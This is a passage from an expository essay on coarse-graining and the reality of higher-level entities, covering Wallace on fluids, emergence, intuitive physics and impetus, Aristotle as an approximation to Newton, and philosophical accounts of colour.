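One is disunity, a view he associates with the philosophers Jerry Fodor, Nancy Cartwright and John Dupré. On this view, each theory is valid in its own domain, and only prejudice makes people treat the theory of smaller things as the better guide to what exists. Wallace thinks this is plausible only where nobody has worked out how two sciences are connected, as with psychology and physics. Physicists can derive much of fluid dynamics from the behaviour of atoms, and this close mathematical connection would be inexplicable if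 the two theories described unconnected things.

Composition is the view that the fluid is all the atoms taken together. Its supporters add a logic of parts and wholes to the atomic theory, along with linking statements such as "the mass of fluid in this region is the number of atoms there times the mass of one atom". Wallace objects that physicists don't use this logic in their derivations. In the clearest ones he knows, they identify the fluid with certain long-wavelength variations in how the particles are distributed. He adds that the sum of the atoms is a set of isolated points, not a smooth continuum.

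That last objection seems weak, because the false part of the fluid description is its smoothness. If "density at a point" means an average over a small region, then the atoms in the region have that density, and their masses add up to the fluid's mass. Composition fails more clearly for a wave on a pond, which isn't made of water the way a wall is made of bricks, since the wave moves on and leaves the water behind.

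Peterken (2023), in *The Ontology of Compositeness Within Quantum Field Theory*, argues that the physics of fundamental particles has no exact notion of "made of". Adding up quantities that are always conserved, such as electric charge, can't determine what a particle is made of, because by that method a neutron could consist of a neutron star and a slightly smaller star of antineutrons. Peterken accepts that composition is a good approximation for weakly bound things, such as a flat-pack chair, which takes a couple of joules to pull apart but has a mass equivalent to about 10¹⁸ joules. By this standard the fluid in the box is made of its atoms, and Wallace allows that it "sorta" is. He denies only that every larger thing has to be related to smaller things in this way.

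### How instrumentalism spreads

The remaining answer is instrumentalism, the view that there are only atoms, "arranged fluid-wise", and that people talk about fluids because it helps them predict and explain. Instrumentalists don't have to say how the fluid is related to the atoms, because they don't think there is a fluid.

Wallace argues that instrumentalists can't deny the existence of fluids alone. They deny that fluids exist because a deeper theory describes the same box without them. But physicists also have a deeper theory of atoms, the quantum mechanics of electrons and nuclei, and a still deeper one in the quantum field theories of particle physics. The best of those, the Standard Model, is itself an approximation, accurate at low energies and large scales, to a theory nobody has yet found. Physicists generally expect even space and time to be consequences of something that is neither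 spatial nor temporal. The instrumentalists' reason therefore counts against every entity in every theory that experiments have confirmed, as well as against scientists, their instruments and the language in which instrumentalists state their view.

An instrumentalist could accept all this and say that only the unknown fundamental things exist. That is consistent, but it makes the word "real" useless for anything people know about, since neither electrons nor caloric would count as real. *Everett and Structure* raises the possibility that there is no fundamental level and the chain of theories goes on forever, in which case this instrumentalist would have to say that nothing exists.

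However, the argument only works against people who reject fluids because a deeper theory doesn't include them. Van Fraassen suspends judgement about atoms because nobody can observe them with the naked eye, so he can still believe in water. Scientists gave up caloric because it couldn't explain the heat from drilling, not because it wasn't fundamental. Someone with a similarly specific objection to fluids, or to beliefs, can still believe in electrons.

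### Dennett's Criterion

Wallace himself proposes that a fluid is a pattern in the behaviour of the atoms. According to his general principle, which he calls Dennett's Criterion, a "macro-object is a pattern", and "the existence of a pattern ..." of theories that include the pattern, in particular their "explanatory power and predictive reliability". The criterion concerns what people can explain and predict, whereas Dennett's compression test concerns how many bits a description needs.

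*Everett and Structure* applies it to phonons, units of vibration in a crystal that behave much like particles. Physicists can create and destroy phonons, detect them by bouncing neutrons off them and sometimes time their flight. They have no better evidence than this for ordinary particles, so Wallace finds it absurd to deny that phonons exist. But a phonon has to last long enough to travel some distance. The shorter its lifetime, the less useful it is to describe the crystal in terms of phonons, and there is no exact lifetime at which they cease to exist. Wallace thinks this doesn't count against phonons, just as the lack of an exact edge doesn't count against a mountain.

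The criterion includes explanation because perfect prediction isn't enough. Wallace (2011), in *Decoherence and Ontology*, imagines a simulation of Kanha National Park in India that is accurate down to the last electron. It would reproduce everything the park's tigers do, but a zoologist would learn no more from it than from the park itself. Wallace says the same about temperature. Someone who tracked every atom in a metal bar but never took an average couldn't explain why heat flows from one end to the other.

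Wallace then asks what the word "real" adds to "useful". It can't mean "existing" in Quine's sense, because anyone who sorts patterns into real ones and mere ones already treats both kinds as existing. It also can't mean that treating the pattern as real is useful, because a physicist who calls fluids real does the same calculations as one who uses fluid dynamics without calling them real.

The criterion may instead be a principle about existence, that a pattern exists if the atoms are arranged in the right way and the pattern meets some further standard. But Wallace's standard is explanation and prediction, whereas Ladyman and Ross's includes compression, and no experiment could decide between them. An experiment also couldn't distinguish someone who believes the principle from someone who regards it as a convenient fiction. The original dispute about fluids would then reappear as a dispute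 about the principle.

### Structure before objects

Wallace concludes that the mistake was to start with a list of objects. Suppose one person thinks that each point of a fluid has a density as a basic property, and that the mass of a region comes from adding up the densities. Another thinks that regions have masses as a basic property, and that density is only the limit of mass divided by volume as the region shrinks. They use the same equations and make the same predictions. Anyone who translates the theory into sentences about objects and their properties has to choose between these accounts, but physicists can understand the theory without choosing.

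For Wallace, the mathematics comes first. Given suitable assumptions about how the atoms start out, some quantities in the atomic theory approximately obey the Navier–Stokes equations. This is a mathematical fact, and it would hold even if nobody had any use for it. Usefulness matters only in the second step, which is to find the most helpful way of putting the mathematics into words. For the box, this is to speak of parts of a fluid that have densities and temperatures.

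On this account, "there are fluids" is true when people describe the box on a large scale, and "there are atoms" is true when they describe it on a small one. Physicists seldom mention both kinds of object in one description, though they do when they say that a subatomic particle left a trail in the vapour of a cloud chamber.

On this account, fluids are more than convenient fictions because a fact about the atoms makes the fluid equations work. But the Navier–Stokes equations assign a density to every point, so the mathematics, like the verbal description, falsely treats the fluid as smooth. Wallace therefore has to say that the atoms obey the equations "approximately", which leaves open how good the approximation has to be. His answer also depends on having the mathematics, and he grants that in most sciences outside physics, ordinary language is too central to treat as a mere gloss on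 equations.

### Levels with dynamics of their own

Carroll and Parola (2024), in *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean*, make it more precise what it takes for a large-scale description to work by itself. Suppose a physicist knows the state a of all the atoms in the box and wants to know the state of the fluid one second later. She can let the atoms move for a second according to their own laws and then take averages. Or she can take averages now and apply the fluid equations for a second. If the results agree, the fluid has dynamics of its own:

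Φ(E_atoms(a)) ≈ E_fluid(Φ(a)).

Here Φ is the coarse-graining, which turns a state of the atoms into a state of the fluid, and each E moves a state forward by one second. The agreement may be approximate and may hold only in some conditions, such as when the box contains enough atoms.

Most coarse-grainings fail this test. Suppose someone watching the Game of Life records only how many cells are on. Three cells can become three, four or none at the next tick. Three in a row make a blinker, which keeps its three cells. Three in an L-shape turn on a fourth cell, completing a square, and three far apart all turn off. No rule based only on the number of cells can always predict the next number. Similarly, someone who records only the density of a gas can't distinguish a gas at rest from one that is moving towards a wall and is about to pile up there. Recording velocity and temperature as well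 makes prediction possible.

A level with its own dynamics still depends on the level below. The atoms determine everything about the fluid, but many different arrangements of atoms, and even different kinds of atom, lead to the same behaviour. The Navier–Stokes equations describe both water and molten iron, with different values for a few quantities such as viscosity, which an engineer can measure without knowing anything about atoms.

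Philosophers and physicists often call such behaviour emergent, and many define emergence as something new or surprising. Carroll and Parola avoid this definition because people differ in what surprises them. They instead classify cases by how the large-scale state relates to the small-scale one.

| Type | How the large-scale state is related to the small-scale state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, featureless | Coarse-graining works, but the small-scale theory doesn't divide the system into parts | Classical mechanics from quantum mechanics |
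| 1a, direct | A short formula gives the state of each large part from the small parts that belong to it | Fluids from molecules |
| 1b, incompressible | As in 1a, but no formula is much shorter than a list of cases | Gliders from cells |
| 2, nonlocal | Some large-scale states depend on small parts that are widely scattered | A treaty between countries |
| 3, augmented | The large-scale state includes something that the small parts don't determine | Consciousness, on some theories |

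Fluids are an example of type 1a, even though a continuous substance seems nothing like a collection of particles. A fluid's density in a region is the number of molecules there times the mass of each, divided by the region's volume. A glider seems much closer to its cells, but there is hardly any way to define one except by listing its shapes. The term "incompressible" can be misleading here, because the list is short, with four stages for each of four headings.

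In type 3, a theory that correctly predicts how a few particles behave would make wrong predictions about some large collections of them. Carroll and Parola see no reason in known physics to expect this. They think the things in types 1 and 2 deserve to be called "real" because one can rarely discard nearly all the information about a system and still predict what it will do. On their account, a fluid can be real without being anything more than its atoms.

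### Error and observers

Peterken objects that Dennett's Criterion makes reality depend on how much error someone will tolerate. He prints noisy chequerboards much like Dennett's frames. A person who wants a rough theory of where the black squares are will accept the chequerboard as real, but a fundamental theory, which allows no error, wouldn't include it.

As with the bettors, however, the size of the error doesn't depend on anyone's tolerance. A physicist's tolerance determines whether she will use the fluid equations for a ten-nanometre cube of gas, but not how much the number of molecules in it varies. The absence of fluids from a fundamental theory doesn't count against them either. If the atomic theory and the atoms' initial state imply that the atoms' averages approximately obey the fluid equations, anyone who accepts the theory should accept that too. Peterken is right that the criterion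 gives no exact point at which a pattern stops being real, but Wallace never claimed that it did.

Dorato (2015), in *Laws of Nature and the Reality of the Wave Function*, objects that "pattern" is a notion about knowers. He quotes Dennett's remark that a pattern is by definition a candidate for pattern recognition, and concludes that on this view the everyday world would be something between reality and fiction, dependent on which language gives the best predictions. He also objects that the way tables and chairs move is only a small part of what they are like.

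This seems right as a criticism of the criterion's wording, since usefulness and explanatory power both involve somebody who uses or explains. But Carroll and Parola's condition doesn't mention an observer, and a gas could satisfy it in a universe without observers. Observers matter in finding the pattern. As Wallace wrote in 2011, scientists have no automatic procedure for deciding which large-scale patterns to look for in a complex system, so they have to think of a description and see whether it works. Dorato's point about tables is harder to answer, because the condition covers only the properties that the coarse-graining keeps, such as density and temperature. The colour of a table would need a separate argument.

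### Coarse-graining as lossy compression

Dennett's sender had to keep every dot, but Rizi compares coarse-graining to lossy compression, which permanently discards some information, as when saving a photograph as a smaller file slightly blurs its edges. The scientist chooses a measure of distortion and a tolerance, then tries to find out whether a few large-scale quantities can describe the system within that tolerance and, if so, which coarse-graining distorts it least.

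If the box is three centimetres wide, a physicist can divide it into 27,000 one-millimetre cubes and record the density, the temperature and the three components of velocity for each. That is 135,000 numbers instead of 6 × 10²⁴. Nobody could recover the positions of the atoms from these numbers, but they are enough to predict a slow, smooth flow.

The best grouping depends on how distortion is measured. Physicists usually group variables that are close together in space. *Coarse-graining dynamics to maximize irreversibility* (2025) instead presents a method that preserves as much information as possible about which direction a process runs, and the resulting descriptions retain features such as repeating cycles and one-way flows. In computational mechanics, researchers group histories that lead to the same predictions about the future. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026)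 treats this as one case of a general scheme in which a large-scale description must follow its own rules, exactly or approximately.

The choice of measure depends on what someone wants to know. If the box contains two gases that react slowly with each other, an engineer studying sound waves can average over both, but a chemist has to record the concentration of each. The engineer and the chemist discard different information about the same molecules, but the gases determine whether either description predicts correctly.

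## Everyday physics and its mistakes

Most people predict how things will move without equations. Someone who slides a book across a table expects it to go a short way and stop, and to go further after a harder push. Both expectations are usually right. But when asked why the book stops, many people say that the push wears off. By Newton's laws this is a mistake, because a moving object needs no push to keep going, and the book stops because friction slows it. Psychologists call the supposed stored push impetus, after a medieval theory of why a stone keeps flying after it leaves the thrower's hand. Like Maxwell's idle wheels, impetus seems not to exist, even though it is useful for describing how things move.

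### Balls from curved tubes

In 1980 the psychologists Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green gave 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and asked them to draw where each ball would go once nothing forced it to curve. The right answer is always a straight line. Fifteen of the students had never studied physics, 22 had taken a course at school and 10 had taken one at college. As The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics* reported that year, 33% drew a curved path for a ball leaving a C-shaped tube, 51% for a ball leaving a spiral tube and 30% for a ball whirled on a string. Some explained in interviews that the tube gives the ball a curving "momentum", which gradually runs out. Students who had never studied physics made the most errors, but some who had taken college courses made them too.

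These results show that the mistake is common, but not that everyone holds a theory of impetus. Two-thirds of the students gave the right answer for the C-shaped tube. People also give different answers to problems that are physically the same. In *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) laid a clear plastic spiral tube flat on a table and asked 80 students to draw the paths of a ball bearing and of pumped water as they left it. Only 31 students drew a straight path for the ball, but 53 did for the water, which most people have seen leave a coiled garden hose.

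Getting the water right didn't reliably help with the ball. Of the students who were right about the water, 58% were right about the ball when the ball problem came second and 37% when it came first, a difference small enough to be due to chance. In a second experiment, the psychologists added a rifle with a curved barrel. One student, who had earned As in two years of school physics, expected the bullet and the water to go straight but the ball to follow the curve of the tube. Others said that liquids, unlike solids, don't pick up curved momentum. Kaiser and colleagues concluded that people first look for a similar case in memory and turn to general ideas about motion, such as impetus, only if they find none.

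Seeing the motion also helps. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults chose the correct path more often when they watched balls leave the tube than when they looked at still pictures. In *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief*, people were more accurate when they had to catch a real ball, so someone may believe in impetus and still put a hand in the right place. But Kaiser, Proffitt and colleagues (1992), in *Influence of animation on dynamical judgments*, found that animation didn't help when the outcome depended on more than one property of the objects. The review *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* concludes that misconceptions often persist even when people handle real things, and suggests that people overgeneralise from how pushing and pulling feel.

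Children's answers suggest that people acquire the idea as they grow up. Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986) gave the tube problem to children aged 4 to 12 in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*. The youngest did as well as college students, and the school-age children did worse. People's mistakes also don't always match the medieval theory. Hecht and Bertamini (2000) found that people believe a thrown ball keeps speeding up after it leaves the hand, but if the push wears off, as the theory holds, the ball should slow down from the start.

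### Simulating physics in the head

According to a rival account, people's intuitions about motion are roughly Newtonian, and their mistakes come mainly from poor information. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* that the mind contains something like a video game's physics engine, which moves objects forward in small steps using approximate rules. Because people can't see exactly where everything is, this engine runs several simulations from slightly different starting positions and combines the results.

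To test this, they showed 13 people 60 towers of ten blocks and asked them to rate, from 1 to 7, whether each would fall. Their model shifted the blocks at random, typically by a fifth of a block's shorter side, and added forces about as strong as a light tap. It then took the average share of blocks that fell. The model's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's average judgments, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation for an exact simulation, with no uncertainty, was only 0.64. People rated one delicately balanced tower among the least stable, although it would in fact have stood. Their judgment was sensible given what they could see, since most towers that look like that one would fall.

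If people predict motion this way, their errors are mostly about positions and forces, not about what exists. But the curved tube is hard to explain this way. Uncertainty about where a ball is should spread the guesses to both sides of the straight path, whereas people's errors follow the bend. This account also doesn't easily explain why the adults who looked at still pictures in 1985 did no better when told to imagine the motion.

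Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019), in *Limits on the Use of Simulation in Physical Reasoning*, looked for mistakes that no simulation should make. They showed 100 people an unstable tower and four heaps of fallen blocks, and asked which heap the tower would leave. The three wrong heaps were impossible because they had blocks missing, an extra block, or blocks of the wrong shape or colour. People got 6.3 of the 14 questions right on average, compared with 3.5 expected from guessing. On questions where one block had changed shape, they did worse than guessing. In another experiment, 60 people watched the first two seconds of a scene, such as two balls rolling down separate ramps, and predicted which would reach the ground first. They got 4.8 out of 12 right on average, compared with 6 expected from guessing.

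The second result is less damaging than it looks because the experimenters designed the scenes to mislead. The first may show only that people can't inspect the details of their own simulations. A simulation could ignore a block's colour, but it could hardly leave out a block without changing how the rest of the tower falls.

The strongest evidence against simulation came from a third experiment, in which a cannonball flew towards a falling pink sphere above a grassy field with a hole in it. Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020) report that people put the chance of the sphere ending up on the grass at 37.4% on average, but the chance of the cannonball hitting the sphere and the sphere then ending up on the grass at 44.7%. The second outcome can't be more likely than the first, because every case of the second is also a case of the first. Someone who counts the outcomes of simulations can't make this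 mistake. The psychologists found the effect again in experiments with 180 and 100 people, in which they varied the wording and the scenes.

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, replied that people simulate only the objects that seem relevant. If a question mentions only the sphere, they may leave out the cannonball. Suppose the sphere starts above the hole and the cannonball has an 80% chance of hitting it. The sphere has a 60% chance of landing on the grass if it is hit and a 5% chance if it is not. The chance of a hit followed by grass is therefore 48%, and the chance of grass by any route is 49%. But someone who leaves out the cannonball half the time when asked only about the sphere will, on average, estimate its chance of landing on the grass at 27%, and so rate a hit followed by grass as more likely.

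Under this model, the effect should shrink when the sphere starts above the grass, where it would land safely without being hit. Bass and colleagues tested 15 scenes with different starting points and paths, and their model closely matched people's answers. The model has one adjustable number, the probability that someone includes an object the question doesn't mention.

More recent work also assumes that people simplify. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) adds rules of thumb to simulation, because simulation alone doesn't fully explain people's answers in some demanding or unfamiliar situations. *Modeling The Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning* (2026) starts from the way game programmers draw objects in fine detail but calculate collisions with much cruder shapes. It uses 2023 experiments on judging when things will collide and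 noticing changes to model the rough shapes that people rely on. A person who treats a chair as a box to predict where it will land is coarse-graining the chair.

This means that people can predict motion well without relying on impetus, even if they mention it when asked to explain. Impetus may still be one of their rules of thumb.

### Why a push seems to wear off

Impetus is a good rule of thumb because nearly everything people push meets resistance. Suppose a force F pushes an object of mass m through a thick liquid, and the liquid resists in proportion to the object's speed v. Newton's second law gives

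m dv/dt = F − bv,

where b measures how strongly the liquid resists. The object speeds up until the resistance equals the push, and then moves steadily at F/b. If m is 1 kg, b is 5 kg/s and F is 10 newtons, it settles at 2 metres per second. The time constant, m/b, is 0.2 seconds, which is how long the object takes to get about 63% of the way to its final speed. After one second it is within 1% of it.

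When the push stops, the speed falls by the same proportion in each fifth of a second:

v = 2e^(−t/0.2).

After 0.2 seconds the object is moving at 0.74 metres per second, and after one second at just over one centimetre per second. It travels 40 centimetres in all. With twice the push, it would have moved twice as fast and coasted twice as far.

Somebody who has never heard of Newton could predict nearly all of this. A steady push produces a steady speed, a harder push produces a higher one, and the object slows to a stop when the pushing ends. The prediction would miss only the first fraction of a second, which is easy to overlook. The object's speed has its own dynamics, in the sense of the last section, because we can predict it without tracking the liquid's molecules.

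Without resistance, the same rule fails badly:

| | With drag, b = 5 kg/s | Without drag |
|---|---|---|
| Speed after 1 second of pushing | 2 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Speed after 10 seconds of pushing | 2 m/s | 100 m/s |
| Speed 1 second after the 10-second push ends | 0.01 m/s | 100 m/s |

The sliding book is an intermediate case. Friction between solids hardly depends on speed, so a steady push that exceeds the friction keeps speeding the book up. But the book still slows to a stop once the push ends. If friction is three-tenths of the book's weight, a book moving at 2 metres per second stops after about 70 centimetres.

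Drag acts directly against a ball's motion, so it slows the ball without bending its path. This means drag doesn't explain the belief that a ball moving in a curve will keep curving. So although impetus theory correctly predicts that pushed objects stop, that isn't evidence for curved impetus.

### Aristotle as an approximation to Newton

In *Aristotle's Physics* (2013), the physicist Carlo Rovelli argues that Aristotle's physics approximates Newton's for objects moving in air or water, "in the same technical sense" in which Newton's approximates Einstein's.

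Aristotle distinguished natural motion, which things have when left to themselves, from violent motion, which an outside agent causes and which soon ends. He held that heavy things naturally fall, that heavier ones fall faster, and that a thing falls faster through a thinner medium. Rovelli summarises this as

v = c(W/ρ)ⁿ,

where v is the speed of fall, W the weight, ρ the density of the medium, c a number that depends on the body's shape, and n some positive power. To compare this with Newton, he takes the resistance to fast motion, which grows with the square of the speed. A falling body stops accelerating when this resistance equals its weight, and if buoyancy is negligible its speed is then given by Aristotle's formula with n = ½.

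In water, a casual observer also sees the steady speed. A steel ball one centimetre across settles at about 1.4 metres per second within a few tenths of a second. In air, the same ball would have to fall well over 100 metres to get close to its steady speed. If someone drops it from the hand beside a ball of the same size and a quarter of the weight, the two land almost together. Rovelli notes that Philoponus had observed by the sixth century that a lead ball doesn't take half as long to fall as one of half its weight.

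Aristotle's account of pushed objects has a similar justification. *Is General Relativity a (partial) Return of Aristotelian Physics?* (2016) points out that Aristotle was correct to make speed proportional to force if one includes friction and ignores acceleration. The speed is then F/b, where b is the friction coefficient. He had more trouble with thrown stones, because he thought the thrower's influence ended when the stone left the hand. He suggested that the surrounding air keeps the stone moving, which Rovelli calls unconvincing. Medieval philosophers introduced impetus to solve this problem.

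Historians have reason to object to the comparison. According to *Special relativity as the limit of an Aristotelian universal friction theory* (2014), they broadly agree that Aristotle had a physics but not a mechanics, since his principles had mechanical consequences but went far beyond what a modern physicist would call mechanical. Many scholars read his *Physics* as an analysis of concepts, not a summary of observations. Rovelli replies that he isn't writing history but translating Aristotle into modern terms, as physicists translate Newton into Einstein's. He also thinks Newton took over Aristotle's distinction between natural and violent motion, with unforced motion in a straight line as the natural kind. But falling is natural for Aristotle and forced for Newton, and a referee of Rovelli's paper considered the similarity only an analogy.

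The mathematics is also a problem. If Aristotle meant that speed is proportional to weight, as his text suggests, then a ball four times as heavy should fall four times as fast. Its final speed is only twice as great, and the discrepancy doesn't shrink however long it falls. In thick liquids and at low speeds, the final speed really is proportional to weight, but then it depends on the liquid's viscosity and hardly at all on its density. Rovelli avoids the problem by leaving the exponent n open. That makes Aristotle right about which things fall faster but not about how much faster, so his theory approximates Newton's less well than Newton's approximates Einstein's.

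### Newton as an approximation to Einstein

Newton assumed that time passes at the same rate for everyone. According to Einstein, a clock moving at speed v runs slow by a fraction of about v²/2c², where c is the speed of light. At 30 metres per second, a typical motorway speed, this is 5 parts in 10¹⁵, or about one second in six million years. Halving the speed cuts the error to a quarter, and low enough speeds make it as small as anyone likes.

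Satellite navigation has to correct for relativity. The satellites travel at nearly 4 kilometres per second, which makes their clocks lose about 7 microseconds a day compared with clocks on the ground. They are also in weaker gravity, which makes their clocks gain about 45 microseconds a day. The net gain is about 38 microseconds a day. Receivers calculate their position from how long signals take to reach them, and light travels more than 11 kilometres in 38 microseconds.

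Newton explained the planets' orbits by a force that acts instantly across empty space. General relativity has no such force, and planets instead follow the straightest available paths through curved spacetime. The two theories make almost the same predictions for most of the solar system, though Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory can explain. A theory can therefore make very accurate predictions and still be wrong about what causes the events it predicts.

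### Whether impetus is real

One might say that impetus is real wherever it predicts well, so it exists in treacle but not in outer space. Caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, is a good test of this view because physicists used it for more than predicting the temperature of mixed water. Newton's calculation of the speed of sound was about 15% too low, and Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected it by arguing that squeezing air releases caloric and warms it. In 1824 Sadi Carnot used caloric to work out which heat engines are the most efficient possible, and his conclusion is still part of physics.

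Success in a range isn't enough to make an abstraction real. Caloric theory was useful for Carnot's engines, but it was wrong about them as well as about the drilled cannon. Its supporters held that caloric can't be created or destroyed, whereas an engine turns some of the heat it takes in into work. Impetus is also a mistaken explanation of why objects slow down in treacle. How far an object coasts depends on the liquid, which it wouldn't if impetus wore off by itself. If the drag coefficient b falls from 5 to 0.5 kg/s, the same object released at 2 metres per second coasts 4 metres instead of 40 centimetres.

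The opposite answer is that only the regularity is real. This fits the ether well, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought carried light waves. Augustin-Jean Fresnel used it to derive formulas for how much light a surface reflects. They correctly give about 4% for light striking ordinary glass head-on. In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan listed caloric and the ether among many successful theories whose central terms refer to nothing, and argued that success is poor evidence of truth. John Worrall replied in 1989 that Fresnel's equations had survived in Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, even though physicists later gave up the ether. On his view, scientists had been right about the structure of light but wrong about what has that structure.

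However, people can also be badly wrong about something that exists. John Dalton thought atoms were indivisible. Physicists later split them but still held that atoms exist, because the things they had split combined in the proportions Dalton described. So it matters whether something in the better theory does most of what people said the old posit did.

The obvious candidate for impetus is momentum, which is mass times velocity. A thrower gives it to a stone, the stone keeps it after leaving the hand, and heavier or faster stones have more. In the thick liquid it even dies away exponentially, since it is proportional to speed. Collisions provide independent evidence of momentum, because a moving object can pass it on to another. The fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan held that impetus increases with a body's speed and quantity of matter, and lasts until something such as air resistance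 overcomes it. He was wrong to think that impetus causes the body to keep moving, but his description is close enough to momentum that one could call it a mistaken theory of something real.

This is harder to say of the idea that a push wears off by itself. Someone who explains the sliding book that way has noticed a real regularity, and may be dimly aware of momentum, but has mistakenly attributed the stopping to the book rather than to friction with the table. The idea of curved impetus in the tube experiments is even harder to defend, because momentum points along a straight line and the ball's next position shows no effect of the bend that the idea could explain.

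## Whether surfaces have colours

People who say that a push wears off attribute a sliding book's slowing to the book alone, when it also depends on the table. Many scientists think that people make a similar mistake about colour, by attributing to a tomato something that happens in their own heads. The psychologist Stephen Palmer, for example, called colour "a psychological property of our visual experiences". Byrne and Hilbert (2003) quote him in *Color realism and color science* and disagree. They think that tomatoes really are red, though they concede that this is probably a minority opinion among colour scientists. They ask whether tomatoes have the property that they appear to have, and what that property is.

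### What the eye discards

A surface's reflectance is the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength. If someone measures it every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700, roughly the visible range, the result is a list of 31 numbers. The eye keeps far fewer. It has three types of cone, the cells responsible for colour vision, which are most sensitive to short, medium and long wavelengths. A cone doesn't register which wavelengths it has absorbed, but only a total:

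response = E₁R₁s₁ + E₂R₂s₂ + … + E₃₁R₃₁s₃₁.

Here E is the amount of light falling on the surface at each wavelength, R is the reflectance and s is the cone's sensitivity.

Suppose somebody alters the reflectance by the amounts d₁ to d₃₁. A cone's response stays the same if

E₁d₁s₁ + E₂d₂s₂ + … + E₃₁d₃₁s₃₁ = 0.

The three types of cone give three such equations for 31 unknowns. That leaves 28 independent ways to change the curve without changing any of the responses. The size of the changes is limited because reflectance has to stay between 0 and 100%. A perfectly white surface, which reflects everything, allows no such changes.

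Metamers are surfaces that reflect light differently but look the same in a given light. They are easier to understand with four bands of light instead of 31. Let B, G, Y and R be the amounts of blue, green, yellow and red light that reach the eye, and suppose the cones' responses are S = 6B, M = 2G + Y and L = G + Y + R.

| | Blue | Green | Yellow | Red | S | M | L | L under a redder lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
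| First surface | 10% | 20% | 80% | 20% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Second surface | 10% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

In even light, both surfaces produce the same three responses, so they look the same. Under a lamp that gives out twice as much red light, the second surface looks redder than the first. A jacket and trousers may likewise match in a shop but not in the street. Lights can be metamers too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* gives the example of pure light at 577 nanometres, which looks the same yellow as an equal mixture of light at 540 and 670 nanometres.

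Colour vision is therefore a form of coarse-graining. Koenderink, van Doorn and Gegenfurtner (2021), in *RGB Colors and Ecological Optics*, describe a surface's red, green and blue coordinates as coarse-grained reflectances. The lost detail seldom matters in nature, because natural reflectance curves are mostly smooth and most possible metamers never occur. Byrne and Hilbert report that metamers are probably uncommon among natural objects, though modern dyes and inks produce many.

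### Seeing the surface through the light

Surfaces look roughly the same colour in different lights, which is known as colour constancy. A tomato looks red both in a sunny garden and in a kitchen with an old-fashioned light bulb, although it sends very different light to the eye. Similarly, coal looks black in sunshine and paper looks white indoors, even when the coal sends out more light. If sunshine is 200 times as bright as the indoor light, coal that reflects 4% of the light falling on it sends out ten times as much light as indoor paper that reflects 80%.

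The cones' responses to one surface don't show how much is due to the surface and how much to the lamp, so most theories of constancy assume that the visual system compares light from the whole scene. This comparison can't keep every surface's appearance constant. The two surfaces in the table look alike under one lamp and different under the other, so at least one must change in appearance when the lamp changes.

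### Six accounts of colour

Byrne and Hilbert use constancy to argue for reflectance physicalism, the view that colours are types of reflectance. If people usually see colours correctly, a colour must be something that a surface keeps when the light changes. It must also help to cause colour experiences, and the visual system must be able to recover it from the cones' responses. Reflectance meets all these conditions. On this view, purple is a large group of reflectance curves, and metamers have the same colour because their curves belong to the same group. Byrne and Hilbert also count light that an object emits or lets through, so that their account includes traffic lights and glasses of beer. This gives one answer to Sellars's puzzle about the pink ice cube, since a cube can let through a certain mixture of light although no single molecule in it does.

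The main difficulty is explaining what unites the curves in a group. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, yellow seems to be any one of a list of microstructures that may never end. These microstructures seem to have nothing in common except that people see them as yellow. An account that was supposed to leave perceivers out may therefore need them.

Eliminativists such as the philosopher C. L. Hardin hold that nothing is coloured. They argue that physics and physiology can explain why a tomato looks red by describing its surface, the light and the nervous system, so its redness plays no part in the explanation. But if redness is a type of reflectance, the explanation already includes it. Watkins and Shech (2025) also point out in *The Metaphysics of Color* that if eliminativism is true, every visual experience is at least partly an illusion. Eliminativists then have to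 explain why talk about colour is so useful. Some are fictionalists, who recommend speaking as if things were coloured. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Color* (1997, revised 2024), eliminativists can say that contrasts are what matter. A chess set with red and yellow pieces is as good as one with black and white pieces, and contrasts between two illusory colours could be just as useful.

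Dispositionalists, who often cite John Locke, hold that a lemon's yellowness is its tendency to look yellow to typical people in daylight. This view explains what all yellow things have in common and allows a lemon to stay yellow in the dark. However, it defines "yellow" using the word "yellow". Byrne and Hilbert add that square things tend to look square, yet nobody concludes that squareness is a tendency to look square. A dispositionalist can reply that people can also identify squares by measuring their sides, but can say what yellow things share only by referring to how they look.

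Jonathan Cohen's relationalism drops the reference to typical people. On his view, the same lemon can be yellow for John and greenish yellow for Susan, who is beside him, and both see it correctly.

Primitivists believe that colours are simple properties of objects, just as they appear to be, and can't be reduced to reflectance or anything else. Their view fits ordinary experience best. Mizrahi (2022) quotes the primitivist Keith Allen, who argues from colour constancy that in seeing colours we experience independent properties of things. But if reflectance already explains why a lemon looks yellow, it is unclear what a simple yellowness would add. Primitivists reply that a table's solidity also causes things, although its molecules do too. The comparison is not very convincing, because physicists can explain solidity from the arrangement of molecules, but nobody has explained how a reflectance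 could give rise to a simple yellowness.

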